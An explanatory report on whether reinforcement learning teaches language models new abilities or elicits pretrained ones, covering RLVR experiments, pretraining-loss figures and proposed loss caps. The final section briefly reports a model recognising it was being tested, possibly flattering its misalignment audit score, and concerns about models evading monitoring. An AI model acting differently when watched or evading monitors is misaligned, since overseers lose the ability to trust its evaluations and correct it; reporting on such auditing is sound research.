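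Even training on combined problems doesn't always teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems. RLVR extended the model's skill to these chains if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but otherwise achieved nothing, although the model could do each part separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

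### Reachable solutions and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results are consistent once we account for what each model could do beforehand. Before any reinforcement learning, Qu measures whether the model ever produces a whole correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill when given the intermediate result and the next operation. A model's component score is its success rate on its weakest component, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

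| Regime | Component skills | Whole solutions | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Present | Within reach | Ordinary RLVR |
| Composition-limited | Present | Out of reach | Worked combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Missing | Out of reach | More pretraining or fine-tuning before RLVR |

If a model produces complete solutions but seems to lack one of their components, Qu suspects the measurement is misleading. The model may be solving the problem another way, or may have memorised the answer.

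Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F then G gives 12134, while G then F gives 82137. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different fine-tuning and then the same RLVR. The table shows first-attempt success before and after RLVR.

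| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems in 9,600 attempts. RLVR then did not improve the two Qwen models. Training on a hundred worked examples that combined F and G was enough to produce occasional successes, which RLVR then made more frequent.

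Qu found in the training records that Gemma, an apparent exception, had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. The elicitation reply is therefore correct about Gemma, because a larger budget did find solutions. But RLVR turned those few solutions into a general ability to solve new problems, nearly half of them at the first attempt. Gemma learned something new if judged by 64 attempts on the test problems, though the whole training run shows that it already had a trace of the ability.

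The component measure worked less well. Some models trained on F and 300 combined examples later improved with RLVR, even though they almost always failed to perform G alone. They had apparently learned G only as part of a sequence. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring components predicts more than measuring whole solutions.

### What has to be in place first

The arithmetic of training explains why a few early successes matter so much. Most of these experiments used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, or all succeed, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that problem. With n attempts and a success rate of s, the chance of a mixed group is

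1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

The chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is about 56% when the model succeeds 5% of the time, but 1.6% when it either succeeds or fails only once in a thousand attempts.

Problems that the model solves occasionally therefore teach it the most. Qu cites a controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who found that gains from reinforcement learning depend strongly on whether the tasks are near the edge of the model's competence. They also found that using part of a fixed computing budget for further training before reinforcement learning could improve the result. The first finding fits either explanation, because the model could often solve a task at the edge of its competence if given more attempts, but learning that task can also bring the next, harder one within reach.

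The base model may also need some general habits. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four that help a model improve through reinforcement learning: checking results, backtracking from a dead end, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Models without these habits improved less under the same training. After further pretraining on text rich in them, a model that had previously stopped improving kept improving. This favours elicitation for the habits themselves, since reinforcement learning mostly used habits the model already had. It leaves open whether a model with these habits can go on to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

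Reinforcement learning seems most likely to add a new ability when the model already has the component skills, the training problems require it to combine them, and it sometimes succeeds or earns partial credit. Training also has to last long enough for early successes to help the model solve harder problems. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. In the paper's hardest-to-memorise setting, the model scored 36.9% when it was fine-tuned on the component skills and then trained with RLVR on combined problems, compared with 10.5% when it was fine-tuned directly on the combined problems.

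These conditions come mostly from small models and artificial tasks. Real problems rarely divide so neatly into components.

### No comparable test for RLHF

No comparable test of RLHF appears to exist. Researchers would have to collect many answers to each prompt from the model before RLHF, and have people judge whether any was as good as a typical answer from the model after RLHF. With 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts, at a minute per answer, the reading would take more than 3,300 hours. A reward model could judge the answers faster, but its errors would affect the result, especially if RLHF had trained the policy against the same reward model. KARL's biomedical reports come closest because they are fairly long written answers, but the grading relied on a list of expected facts.

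RLHF has one advantage over RLVR as a way of teaching. A reward model gives different scores to 16 poor answers, so the policy can start improving before it has produced a good one. But RLHF usually keeps the policy fairly close to its starting model and stops before overoptimisation begins. ProRL needed a very weak KL penalty, repeated changes of reference model and thousands of GPU-hours to move beyond its starting model on a few puzzles. Its reward was also much harder to exploit than a reward model's score.

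## What leading models show about pretraining and later training

Outside researchers can't give the base models behind ChatGPT and Claude thousands of attempts at a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those models private. But in late 2026, both companies published figures for how well their base models predict text. Comparing these figures with the finished models' test results gives a rough idea of how much ability can change while the base model's skill at prediction stays the same.

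They cover all later training together, including RLHF. The largest gains came with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and get much of their skill from RLVR.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. They do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

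Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly between about two tokens. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

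A good predictor is also a good compressor. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that, with logarithms to base 2, the same average is the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10.

Later training doesn't affect pretraining loss because developers measure it on the pretrained model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two assistants built on the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if one solves twice as many problems as the other.

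### Pachocki's case for pretraining

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" what a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining gives a model knowledge, and that supervised fine-tuning and RLVR let the model access it. Both views are close to the elicitation explanation.

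The post supports this with OpenAI's own losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures.

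The timing of the mathematical results fits Pachocki's view, because years of reinforcement learning on weaker base models had not produced them. But the model at 0.76 also had OpenAI's newest post-training, so we can't tell from the timing whether the stronger base model or the post-training made the difference.

Progress in the years before 2026 is harder to explain by pretraining alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from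 post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

### The acceleration of 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

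The exact ratio is uncertain. 机器之心 reports a range of roughly four to ten times from METR's analysis but, more importantly, cautions that ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much. The opposite happened in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast that April, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly.

So each measure has sped up without a matching change in the other. This is good evidence that loss is not a complete measure of capability, but it doesn't give a reliable way to convert changes in loss into changes on the index. A fall of 0.01 in loss may not mean the same thing at 0.75 as at 0.95, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at every level.

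The cause of the 2026 acceleration is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. On this account, the steep rise partly reflects a backlog, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

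The usual explanation for the speed-up in 2024 is the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that both changes reflect the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic began later.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength, but his comparisons show how much it can fail to measure. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them, with Epoch AI's public scores as a check. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the index.

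| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company, because each company used its own test. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. Epoch AI's margins of error for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be noise, but the small change from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 could be noise.

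Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit Pachocki's view better. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI of 169.9, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225 and an AECI of 186.3. Of the seven models for which 机器之心 gives both figures in that period, only one, an internal model from August, had a lower AECI than a model with a higher loss. But later models usually had both better pretraining and better post-training, so comparing models by date can't separate the effects of the two.

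### Progress at a fixed perplexity

In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate them with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the log-perplexity of the base model behind each one. He then fitted a formula of this form:

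ECI = constant − a × (base model's log-perplexity) + b × (release date of the finished model)

Among models whose base models predict text equally well, the estimated yearly gain, b, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same era of reasoning models. The estimate of b is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

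The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and most reasonable changes of method made little difference. More drastic changes, such as using a single developer's models, moved the estimate further, though 52% stayed within their margins of error. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The 52% also doesn't measure post-training alone, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months without lowering perplexity. Those improvements may include better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and developers' growing attention to the kinds of tests that make up the index.

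### Why equal loss doesn't separate teaching from eliciting

These results show that later training matters a great deal to what a model can do in use. But a better training method may draw more from the same base model, so improvement without a better base doesn't prove that later training taught the model something.

Suppose a base model attempts 100 problems. It solves 30 of them half the time, another 30 once in 50 attempts, and the remaining 40 never, even in 10,000 attempts. One developer's post-training makes only the first 30 reliable, so the finished model scores 30%. Two others start from the same base model and both reach 60%:

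| Developer | Problems made reliable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 30 easy ones and the 30 rare successes | 60% |
| B | The 30 easy ones and 30 that the base model never solved | 60% |

By the standard of 10,000 attempts, developer A only elicited abilities, while developer B taught some. Both finished models have the same pretraining loss and the same score, so comparing those numbers can't tell them apart. That would require sampling each base model many times, as Yue and colleagues did with smaller models. Ivanov's 19 models would be good candidates because their base models are public.

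The evidence for Pachocki's claim has the same gap. Better results after lower loss fit the idea that post-training harnesses what pretraining supplied, but a stronger base model might also be able to learn abilities in reinforcement learning that a weaker one could not.

### Other reasons for a gain at equal loss

Some of the gain comes from computation at the time of use. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, while the entries for the two earlier Sonnets list no such budget. A reasoning model's score therefore reflects both what it learned and how long it could reason. These effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also teaches the model to use the extra time well. Neither effect shows up in the loss, and Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said writing out reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

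The boundary between pretraining and later training is also blurred. If a developer adds a small amount of carefully chosen mathematics near the end of pretraining, the average loss on ordinary code may hardly change, but reinforcement learning may then achieve much more. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, extra text rich in mathematics and reasoning greatly increased what a small model gained from RLVR. Anyone comparing models at equal loss would credit that gain to later training, although pretraining had prepared the model for it. Conversely, Kaplan warns that developers could move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the published loss would not reflect it.

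The choice of test text matters because two base models with the same average loss may have different strengths, one in chemistry and the other in law. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss may have fallen faster than their general ability rose. But for open models, Ivanov found that web text, code and a mixed collection all gave about the same result, although the individual datasets within them agreed less closely.

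Models that divide the same text into tokens differently can have different losses per token, even if they predict it equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new model has the same total loss but divides the file into 950 tokens, its loss per token is 0.95, and it looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, pretraining may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the nearly flat line suggests. Ivanov's perplexities are adjusted for such differences.

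### Limits on pretraining loss

Much of this debate is about safety policy. Pachocki proposed a series of shared ceilings, set partly by loss. Each AI company would promise to stay below a ceiling until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. Loss is useful here because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also be a better guide than computation, which several existing laws use. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in both California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

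But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had raised the general problem almost two years earlier, noting that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more capable AI. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

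Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they end pretraining, since customers pay for the finished product. He further argues that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous because one badly designed reward can reinforce bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models are harder to monitor because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

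How well a cap would work in the long run depends partly on whether later training teaches new abilities or only elicits those the base model already has. If it only elicits, progress under a cap should slow as developers run out of abilities to elicit. If it can also teach, as the experiments with invented string functions suggest, there may be no such limit. Ivanov's straight-line fit over 18 months can't show whether the gains were beginning to level off. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.
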